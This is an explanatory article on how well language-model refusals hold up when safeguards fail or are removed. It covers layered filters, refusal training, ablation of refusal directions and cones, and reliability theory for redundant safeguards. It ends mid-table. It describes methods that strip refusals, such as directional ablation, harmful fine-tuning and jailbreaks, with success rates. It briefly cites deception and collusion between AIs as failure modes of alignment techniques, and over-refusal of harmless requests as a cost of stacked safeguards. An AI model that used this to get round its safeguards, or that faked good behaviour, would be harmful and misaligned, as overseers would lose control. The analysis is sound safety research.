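# Whether a language model's refusals survive when its parts fail, are removed or are changed

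## How a model refuses, and what can fail, be removed or be changed

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The models learn from an enormous range of writing, some of which could help a person do harm, so developers train them to decline certain requests. Researchers call this refusal. Companies then add further safeguards around the model, mainly written instructions and filters that check its input and output.

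All of these parts can break or change. Memory chips develop faults, engineers compress models to fit cheaper hardware, customers retrain them for their own work, and some people try to remove the refusals. Whether the model still refuses afterwards depends a good deal on which part produced the refusals.

### One request on its way through a system

Suppose somebody asks a chat assistant how to build a bomb. Before the model receives the question, the software adds a *system prompt* before the question. This is a block of instructions from the company running the product, and it might list subjects to avoid. An *input filter*, often a smaller model used only to recognise some class of harmful material, checks the question and can block it. If the question gets through, the model starts writing a response, which may be a refusal. An *output filter* checks the response as it appears and can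 cut it off partway.

The user may see the same short apology in every case, so a refusal on the screen is weak evidence about the model, because a filter may have produced it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one that the public can copy and change) gets it without the company's filters.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this kind of layering for the company's Astra model: trained refusals, then classifiers around the model, then detection of abuse after the fact. On OpenAI's own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, leaving 8.5% for the other layers to catch, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. According to the system card for both (Anthropic, 2026), the general-purpose version, Fable 5, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. When a biology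 classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), which means that much of Fable 5's caution in biology comes from outside its weights.

The parts are not always fully separate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter whose first stage is a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers while the model writes. Suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier model. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the numbers. But damage to the model could disrupt the probe as well as the trained refusals, whereas it would not affect a wholly separate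 filter.

The system prompt can also help a model refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, altered the weights of several chat models to disable refusal, then counted how often harmful requests succeeded. For Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, they succeeded 22.6% of the time with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Alibaba's Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference (79.2% with it and 74.8% without). Meta's prompt contains explicit safety guidance and Alibaba's is minimal, but further tests led the researchers to doubt that the wording alone explains the gap.

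### Inside the model

Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. The list at a given layer is that token's *activation*. A layer does not replace the list; it adds to it, in two steps. Leaving out some details, and writing $x_i$ for the activation of token $i$ as it enters a layer,

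$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens through several *attention heads* working in parallel. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) step then processes each token separately, using thousands of small units called *neurons*. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel versions of the MLP, called *experts*, and sends each token through only a few. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

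The *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what every head and neuron does. They stay the same between requests, while activations are computed anew for each one. An experimenter can therefore edit the stored weights or alter the activations during a run. Because each component adds its output to a running total, an experimenter can also fairly easily leave one component's output out and observe the effect, which is called an *ablation*. Besides a piece of the architecture, the ablated component can also be a direction in the space of activations. In each of 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues found one such *refusal direction*, and erasing it stopped most refusals.

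Refusal in a language model takes whatever internal form training happens to give it, because nobody designed a mechanism for it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) contrasts this with traditional safety engineering, where designers lay out a mechanism and decide how it should behave when part of it breaks.

### What training on refusals teaches

Developers usually start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, set out OpenAI's version. For the model o3, the reward for a safety-related request depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5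 they changed the reward to

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer earns nothing and an unhelpful refusal earns little, so the model learns to give a partial, harmless answer where it can.

A model can learn a crude form of refusal from very little data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with about 2% of the requests on two lists of harmful ones, and with 21% on jailbreak-style tests. It also refused most harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim deleted the stock apology from the training answers and kept only the explanation, the share of these harmless requests that the model answered rose from 39% to 71% on one test set and from 41%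 to 60% on another. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one list and rose to 6% on the other.

A further experiment suggests why. Kim and Kim added the apology only to training answers for requests containing the word "shoot", and the share of harmless "shoot" questions the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. Part of what the model had learned was a link between an alarming word and an apology. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model during training and found a similar spillover, with the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reaching about 10% in the early and middle phases.

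Training of this kind also changes the start of an answer much more than the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, token by token, and found that their predictions differed most over the first few tokens of the answer. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons: people who write example refusals put the apology first; training methods penalise large departures from the original model, so changing only a few tokens incurs little penalty; and the opening tokens strongly influence everything after them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way. Models like o3, which reason about a written policy before they answer, may be a partial exception. The finding about the first tokens also doesn't show which components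 inside the model produce them.

### Failure, removal and modification

A part *fails* when it breaks and no longer does its job. It is *removed* when somebody takes it out, and *modified* when somebody or something alters it but leaves it in place. Any of these can happen by accident or on purpose.

| | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A worn memory cell flips one bit of a stored weight | Someone floods an input filter with traffic until it stops responding |
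| Removal | An engineer moves the product to a new server and forgets the system prompt | A researcher ablates an attention head to learn whether refusal depended on it |
| Modification | A firm fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records, and the refusals weaken | Someone fine-tunes a model on harmful examples so that it stops refusing |

The rows overlap in places, since deleting a weight both removes a part and changes the model, and some researchers don't use these categories. In *TamperBench*, a test suite for open-weight models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call any change to a model's weights or internal representations "tampering". They distinguish developers who unintentionally weaken the safeguards while adapting a model to a harmless task from people who weaken them deliberately.

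Evidence that a model's refusals survive random faults is not evidence that they survive attacks. A random fault can hit any of billions of weights, while an attacker looks for the ones that refusals depend on. A model could keep refusing after a million random faults and still stop after one well-chosen edit.

Jailbreaks don't fit in the table because they leave every part of the model in place and intact. Their effect inside the model can still resemble the loss of a part. Coalson and Hong tried six kinds of jailbreak and measured drops of up to 83% in activity along the refusal direction.

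### Failing open and failing closed

Some electric locks use current to hold the door shut, so the door unlocks in a power cut. These locks *fail open*, which suits a fire exit. Others use current to draw back the bolt, so the door stays locked in a power cut. These locks *fail closed*, which suits a strongroom.

The same choice arises in the ordinary code around an input filter. If the filter does not reply in time, the software can pass the request to the model, which keeps the service running, or reject it, which annoys users with harmless requests. The hand-over from Fable 5 to Opus 5 happens when a working classifier has flagged something, so it does not settle what happens when the classifier crashes, which depends on the surrounding code.

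Nobody chose how the model itself behaves when its refusal mechanism fails. Coalson and Hong argue that current models fail open, because suppressing a single internal feature can be enough to make them comply even though several features are involved in refusal. The other features provide no functional redundancy, since they don't keep the model refusing without the suppressed one. This is probably because models learn to answer before they learn to refuse, so they still answer when refusal is removed.

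### How studies measure refusal

Most studies give a model a fixed list of harmful requests. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model refuses. The *attack success rate* is the share that lead to a response that a judge considers harmful. The two rates need not add up to 100%, and the remainder can be large for damaged models.

The cheapest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 of them. Apart from provider blocks and error messages, it counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of the phrases and is at least ten characters long. A rule like this can process hundreds of thousands of responses at no cost, but it can err in both directions. If a model answered a request for an email that tricks people out of their passwords with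 "I'm sorry your last attempt flopped. Here is a better one", followed by a usable email, a list that includes "I'm sorry" would count the reply as a refusal. If the model instead answered "Stealing passwords is a crime and it ruins people's lives", the reply would count as a successful attack because it contains no stock phrase. Models trained with Kim and Kim's explanation-only method refuse in much this way, so a phrase list could easily misclassify their refusals as compliance.

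The ten-character rule also counts the gibberish reply "lamp the the seven of lamp" as a successful attack. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 5. After a hardware fault it refuses 20, answers 5, and produces gibberish for the other 75. Attack success is now 80% by the phrase count, although the model gave no more harmful answers than before. It is still 5% according to a judge that looks for harmful content, which could be misread as evidence that the safeguards survived. The model has lost most of its refusals along with its ability to write, and the 75 gibberish replies are harmless only because they are incoherent. A milder fault that removed the refusals but left the writing intact might turn those replies into real instructions.

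Graded scores share this blind spot. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a language model judge whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is, with the last two rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Hossain and colleagues use a score that gives 0 to both refusals and gibberish. This works for measuring how much help an attacker got, but not for testing whether refusal survived. Reporting refusals separately and testing whether the model still works fixes the problem. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They did this to avoid mistaking broken models for dangerous ones, but the check also catches broken models that look safe. *Locating and Steering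 Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) had human raters label compliance, refusal and coherence separately. Its model judge agreed with the raters' consensus on 94.8% of the 97 responses where the two could be compared. In all five errors, the judge labelled a reply as compliant when both raters had labelled it safe.

The size of phrase matching's error depends on the responses being judged. Souly and colleagues compared it with human ratings of 1,361 responses, many of them to jailbreaks that leave a model rambling, and found that it overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found it more accurate on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an automated prompt attack, where it counted 68 successes and their single human annotator counted 48. OpenAI's moderation tool did worse, missing 35 of the 48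 and flagging 45 other responses, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs. That tool rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable than Llama-2, another classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, and the annotator found little difference. But under all eight automated judges, ablating the refusal direction did far more damage than the prompt attack, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A collapse in refusals should therefore be detectable whichever judge is used, but a gap of three points may not be.

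Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken some of them to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Trying each request many times and keeping the most harmful response measures something different from trying it once. Before-and-after tests on one model have an advantage because the experimenter can hold the requests, the number of tries, the system prompt and the judge fixed, and change only the part in question.

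A model that always answered "I cannot help with that" would have a perfect refusal rate, so careful studies also measure *over-refusal*, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim used XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Studies also need a rule for partial answers. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. Its model judge and a human annotator disagreed twice, both times over whether a refusal was partial or full. This distinction will matter more as developers train models to answer in part, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, because the refusal rate can then fall without any loss of safety.

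## What reliability theory says about backup safeguards

A refusal rate measures one safeguard, but most products have several. Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems fail when their parts do, shows how to calculate how often all the safeguards fail together. The calculation is simple, but it usually assumes that the parts fail independently, and engineers spent much of the 1980s arguing over whether they do.

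### Three safeguards that each miss 5%

A safeguard *misses* a harmful request when it lets the request through. Take a system in which any one of $n$ safeguards can refuse, so that a harmful request succeeds only if all of them miss it. If safeguard $i$ misses with probability $q_i$, and a miss by one makes a miss by another no more or less likely, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n,$$

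which is $q^n$ when every safeguard has the same miss rate $q$. Three safeguards that each miss 5% of harmful requests would together let through $0.05^3 = 0.000125$ of them. That is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000, where a single safeguard would let through one in 20. A fourth would bring it down to one in 160,000.

### Shared causes

These figures no longer hold if one cause can defeat several safeguards at once. For instance, a request in a rare language might get past the input filter, the model's trained refusals and the output filter because the training data for all three was mostly English. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy.

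The simplest way to add them to the calculation is the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all the safeguards together, and that the rest are independent. For three safeguards,

$$P(\text{all miss}) \approx \big((1-\beta)q\big)^3 + \beta q.$$

If a tenth of the failures are shared, this gives $0.045^3 + 0.005 \approx 0.0051$. About 0.51% of harmful requests get through, about forty times as many as before, and nearly all of them do so because of shared failures (the second term). A fourth safeguard would barely help, because adding safeguards cannot reduce the total below $\beta q$, which is 0.5% here. Halving the shared fraction would cut the total to about 0.26%.

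The model is crude because it assumes that a cause defeats either one safeguard or all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook for risk analysts reserves it for cases where data are scarce or a simple method is enough. The NRC's own plant models use separate parameters, estimated from records of past failures, for causes that disable two components, three components and so on. If half of each safeguard's shared failures struck all three safeguards and the other half struck only one other, the total would be 0.28% instead of 0.51%. The tenth used here is an illustration, and the figure for a real set of filters could be much higher.

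Safeguards can also fail together without any shared part or shared history, simply because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Imagine that nine in ten harmful requests are easy, and each safeguard misses 1% of those, while the remaining tenth are hard and each safeguard misses 41%. Each still misses 5% overall. Even if the three fail independently on any given request, together they miss

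$$0.9 \times 0.01^3 + 0.1 \times 0.41^3 \approx 0.0069,$$

or 0.69%, which is worse than the beta-factor result. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that variation of this kind generally makes a redundant system less reliable than independence would predict.

He also shows that deliberate diversity can reverse the effect. In the same example, if a different tenth of the requests is hard for each safeguard, each one still misses 5%, but all three together miss only 0.0013%, about a tenth of what they would miss if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply this to computer security in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, arguing that each layer should be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. A mediocre filter that fails on different requests from the model may therefore be a better backup than an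 excellent one that fails on the same requests.

### The cost in harmless requests

Every safeguard that can refuse on its own also adds wrongful refusals. If each of the three independently refuses 2% of harmless requests, the system refuses $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9%, of them, because a request gets an answer only when all three let it pass. Industrial engineers face the same problem when a safety system shuts down a plant for no reason. An international standard requires them to specify how often this may happen, but according to *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020), they are often preoccupied with missed emergencies and unfamiliar with the idea of a false-trip rate. Studies of refusal that report only attack success similarly leave out how often the model refuses harmless requests.

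One remedy is a vote, in which the system refuses only if at least two of the three safeguards object. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes this arrangement as a way to tolerate both kinds of failure. The chance that at least two of three independent safeguards make the same mistake is

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3,$$

where $q$ is the miss rate for harmful requests or the false-refusal rate for harmless ones.

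| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed, if independent | Harmful requests missed, if a tenth of misses are shared | Harmless requests refused, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Three, any one can refuse | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 5.9% |
| Three, two must agree | 0.73% | 1.1% | 0.12% |

If the safeguards fail independently, the vote lets through 58 times as many harmful requests as a rule that lets any single safeguard refuse. If their failures share causes, the vote lets through only about twice as many and still avoids most of the false refusals. False refusals can share causes too, such as an alarming word in an innocent question. If a tenth of them did, the vote would wrongly refuse 0.30%. The case for letting any single safeguard refuse is therefore strongest when the safeguards are independent.

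Voting works better for filters than for trained refusal. If two of three filters pass an answer, the system can release it even though the third blocked it, but a vote can't override the model's own refusal because the model hasn't produced an answer to release.

### Which parts have to fail

A system has *fault tolerance of degree k* if refusal persists after the loss of any $k$ components from a stated set. A *minimal cut set* is a group of components whose combined loss defeats refusal, but refusal would survive if any one of them still worked. A system can have several minimal cut sets of different sizes, and $k$ is one less than the size of the smallest. If any one of three safeguards can refuse on its own, the only minimal cut set contains all three, so the system tolerates the loss of any two. If refusal requires votes from two of the three, any pair is a minimal cut set, so the system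 tolerates the loss of any one.

Fault tolerance covers only failures "from a stated set" of parts. Three filters may tolerate the loss of any two, but if one routine collects their verdicts and lets everything through when it crashes, that routine is a cut set of size one, which engineers call a single point of failure. Counting the filters would not reveal it. Coalson and Hong found that the refusal direction inside a model can also be a single point of failure.

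An engineer guarding against accidents can use probabilities to decide which cut sets to worry about. Suppose refusal fails either if part A breaks, which happens once in a million requests, or if parts B and C both break, which happens once in a hundred. Money spent on A to prevent accidents would be largely wasted. But an attacker who can disable any one part will choose A, however rarely it breaks by accident. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) argues similarly that a pipeline network or power grid with no likely route to accidental failure can still collapse under a planned attack.

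Their alternative is to work out the worst case. An attacker with a limited budget chooses which parts to disable, the operator runs whatever is left as well as possible, and the analyst looks for the choice that does the most damage:

$$\max_{x \in X} \; \min_{y \in Y(x)} \; c\,y.$$

Here $x$ is the attack, $X$ the set of attacks the budget allows, $Y(x)$ the ways of operating the damaged system, and $c\,y$ the cost of operating it in way $y$. For refusal, we need only ask whether the budget allows the attacker to disable any cut set. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system perfectly. They defend this as prudent because a less informed attacker can do no more harm. The assumption is almost literally true for an open-weight model.

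The number of parts in a cut set is still only a rough guide to how hard the set is to disable. Three parts that one edit can disable offer less protection than one part that nobody knows how to reach. Littlewood and Strigini also argue against abandoning probability, because a defender still doesn't know when an attack will come or whether it will work. Their argument holds for an attacker who can only send requests. If 0.0125% of harmful requests get through, an attacker who keeps varying them should need about 8,000 attempts on average. If 0.51% get through, the average should be about 200. A defender can learn almost nothing from these percentages about an attacker who can delete parts of the system.

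### Testing whether independent work fails independently

In the 1970s, software engineers borrowed the idea of backups from hardware. In *N-version programming*, separate people write several programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The very high reliability expected of this method depended on the programs failing independently.

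*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not weed out mistakes that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a well-tested reference program. They counted any difference as a failure.

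The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j),$$

that is, one minus the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one. By the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, this predicts about 127 such inputs in the million. There were 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

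Contact between classmates is unlikely to explain the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined, because each one involved programs from both universities. Some mistakes were just easy to make, which fits the idea that parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Four programs compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which gives a different result once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

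Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students called the study's programming casual and its testing inadequate. They pointed to their own study of six programs, written under stricter rules, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team's 64-page specification had also dictated the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a NASA-led team, including John Kelly, one of the critics, that analysed 20 further programs and also rejected the assumption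 that programs fail independently.

I would not read any of this as showing that backups are useless, and neither did Knight and Leveson.

Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.07% for a single program and 0.004% for a vote among three, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, the vote's failure rate would have been about 0.00015%.

Two recent studies repeat the test with programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 working programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake, even when they came from different companies and wrote in different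 programming languages. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures when the programs ran singly.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming problems and twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. These percentages come from programming problems, so they don't carry over to safeguards. But a filter and a chat model that one company built from the same base model, with similar examples of harm, probably have at least as much in common as two students writing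 programs 3,000 miles apart.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), Dung and Mai asked the same question about AI safety methods in general, with a focus on catastrophic harm. They assumed that no single method is reliable enough, so safety has to come from using several at once. If ten methods each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, that would happen in 10% of cases. Dung and Mai therefore looked for *failure modes*, meaning conditions under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing, that several methods share.

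Two of the seven techniques, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF), are common ways to train refusals. RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, and RLAIF replaces the people with an AI system that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for AI systems to solve, and a new system is then trained on the results. Representation engineering finds and alters directions in a model's activations. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

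The table shows whether they think each condition could defeat each technique. "Cost" means that developers may be unwilling to accept the technique's expense or the loss of performance it causes. "Deception" means that models learn early in training to fake good behaviour. "Narrow training" means that fine-tuning a model on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other ways.

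| Technique | Cost | Extreme or sudden progress | Deception | Collusion between AIs | Narrow training | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
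| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training need few resources, but their weaknesses overlap almost completely. Everything that could defeat RLHF could also defeat the other two, so adding them would cover none of RLHF's weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

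The verdicts are Dung and Mai's own judgments, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some verdicts rest on experiments, such as the finding that narrow training can corrupt models that had been through RLHF. Others rest on a sentence or two of argument. The table and the text also disagree in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai chose general failure modes, which are the most likely to be shared, and left out those specific to one technique. They did not assess monitoring or other safeguards around the model, whose failure modes might overlap less.

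A table of this kind can suggest where to look for shared causes, but even a flawless one could not establish correlation, because it contains no probabilities. Suppose two techniques share a condition that arises with probability $c$, and under that condition each fails with probability $f$, independently of the other. The probability that the condition arises and both techniques fail is $cf^2$. If $c$ is 10% and $f$ is 50%, that is 2.5%. If $c$ is 1% and $f$ is 5%, it is 0.0025%, a thousand times less, but the table would show the same two entries in both cases.

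A developer can measure how much the failures of existing safeguards overlap by running each safeguard separately on the same harmful requests. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance, $F_i F_j / T$, where $F_i$ and $F_j$ are the two failure counts and $T$ is the number of tests. If two filters each miss 50 of 1,000 requests, they should both miss two or three by chance. If they both miss 20, the second filter is a much weaker backup than its own miss rate suggests.

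It is harder to prove that a system achieves the failure rate calculated by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption when the required reliability is extremely high. The three-safeguard example is less extreme, but a developer would still need to test about 24,000 representative harmful requests, with no misses, to be 95% confident that no more than 0.0125% get through. If 0.51% got through, about 600 requests would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

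## Experiments that remove directions in a model's internal activity

Backups are easy to count when the safeguards are separate programs. Trained refusal is inside the model, where nothing is labeled, so the surest way to learn what it depends on is to remove something and see whether the model still refuses. In much of this work, researchers remove a direction in the model's internal activity. Early results suggested that refusal depends on just one direction. Later studies found many, but an extra direction is a backup only if it can keep the model refusing after the others are removed.

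### Removing and adding a direction

An activation with two numbers, such as (3, 4), can be drawn as an arrow on graph paper. Removing the direction of the first axis sets the first number to zero and leaves (0, 4). Mathematicians call this a *projection* because it flattens the arrow onto the line at right angles to the removed direction.

A direction doesn't have to follow an axis. For any direction $r$ of length 1, removing it from an activation $x$ gives

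$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r,$$

where $r \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $r$. If $r$ is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) extends 5 units along it, which is its whole length, so the removal leaves (0, 0). The activation (4, −3) does not extend along $r$ at all and stays as it was. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a refusal direction usually draws a little on many of them, so removing it is not the same as switching off a neuron. *Directional ablation* means doing this subtraction while the model runs, so that later steps cannot use the direction.

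A direction is *necessary* for refusal if removing it ends refusal, and *sufficient* if adding it causes refusal, even of harmless requests. A direction can be one without the other. If a model has directions that really back each other up, each should be sufficient but not necessary, just as either of two smoke alarms can wake a household.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues made the single-direction finding in 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Removing the direction led to many more unsafe answers. In a test on 100 harmless requests, adding the direction caused refusals. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

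An ablation might damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers also gave the edited models standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. Most scores barely changed. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 79.9% before. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell (by 2.3 points for the same model), possibly because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse.

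The direction is necessary for refusal only to a degree. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, so the attack failed on more than a third. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and warn that the name "refusal direction" only describes what the direction does. It might represent "harm" or "danger". If so, removing it would impair the model's ability to recognize harm more than its ability to refuse, though the model would give harmful answers in either case.

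The word "sufficient" also needs qualifying. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models two-choice questions and told them either to answer or to keep the answer secret. They then copied activations from one run into the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying from the answering run at a single position made the model reveal the answer every time. Copying the other way produced no refusals at one position and refusals 84% of the time at three.

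In the larger 14B and 32B versions, Liu and colleagues still found one average direction that separated refusing from answering, but adding or removing it had very little effect. A direction can therefore differ between refusals and answers without controlling whether the model refuses. Most of these experiments tested models instructed to keep something secret, and refusals of harmful requests may work differently, so the results call for caution about Arditi and colleagues' result more than they contradict it.

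### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found whole *cones* of them. A cone contains every direction that you can make by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \cdots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\},$$

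leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. With two basic directions the cone is a wedge, like a slice of pizza. In principle every direction in the slice works like the original one: remove it and the model answers harmful requests, add it and the model refuses harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The directions they sampled from the wider cones were less reliable, especially in small models.

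A direction belongs to the cone only if removing it alone, with the rest left in place, ends refusal, so the five dimensions don't act as five backups. Suppose both axes in the earlier example are refusal directions. Removing the first turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), which keeps everything along the second axis, yet the model answers the harmful request. A cone with more dimensions therefore has more directions whose removal is enough to end refusal.

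The untouched direction doesn't keep the model refusing, partly because directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Imagine that the next layer adds the first number to the second. An intact (3, 4) becomes (3, 7), while the edited (0, 4) stays (0, 4). The second direction ends up at 4 instead of 7, even though the edit didn't change it directly. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in real models, removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

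They therefore proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, in every layer examined,

$$\cos(x, \lambda) = \cos(x_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x, \mu) = \cos(x_{-\lambda}, \mu),$$

where $x_{-\mu}$ is the activation after removing $\mu$ from the running model, and the cosine measures how closely an activation lines up with a direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). In words, removing either direction leaves the other as strong as before.

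Several directions came close to this standard and still affected refusal, but removing any one of them did less damage than removing the original direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together raised the attack success rate step by step, and it took four to do more damage than the original did alone. Refusal therefore seems to have parts that can fail separately, but in Gemma the other parts did not make up for the loss of the most important direction. The search may have missed more distinct mechanisms because it used the same target responses every time.

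### When several directions would be backups

A model has *structural redundancy* if it contains several features related to refusal. It has functional redundancy only if some of them can keep it refusing after others are lost. Suppose researchers find two refusal-related directions, A and B, in a model. At least three arrangements are possible:

| Arrangement | After losing A | After losing B | After losing both | Tolerates any single loss? |
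|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B back each other up | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Yes |
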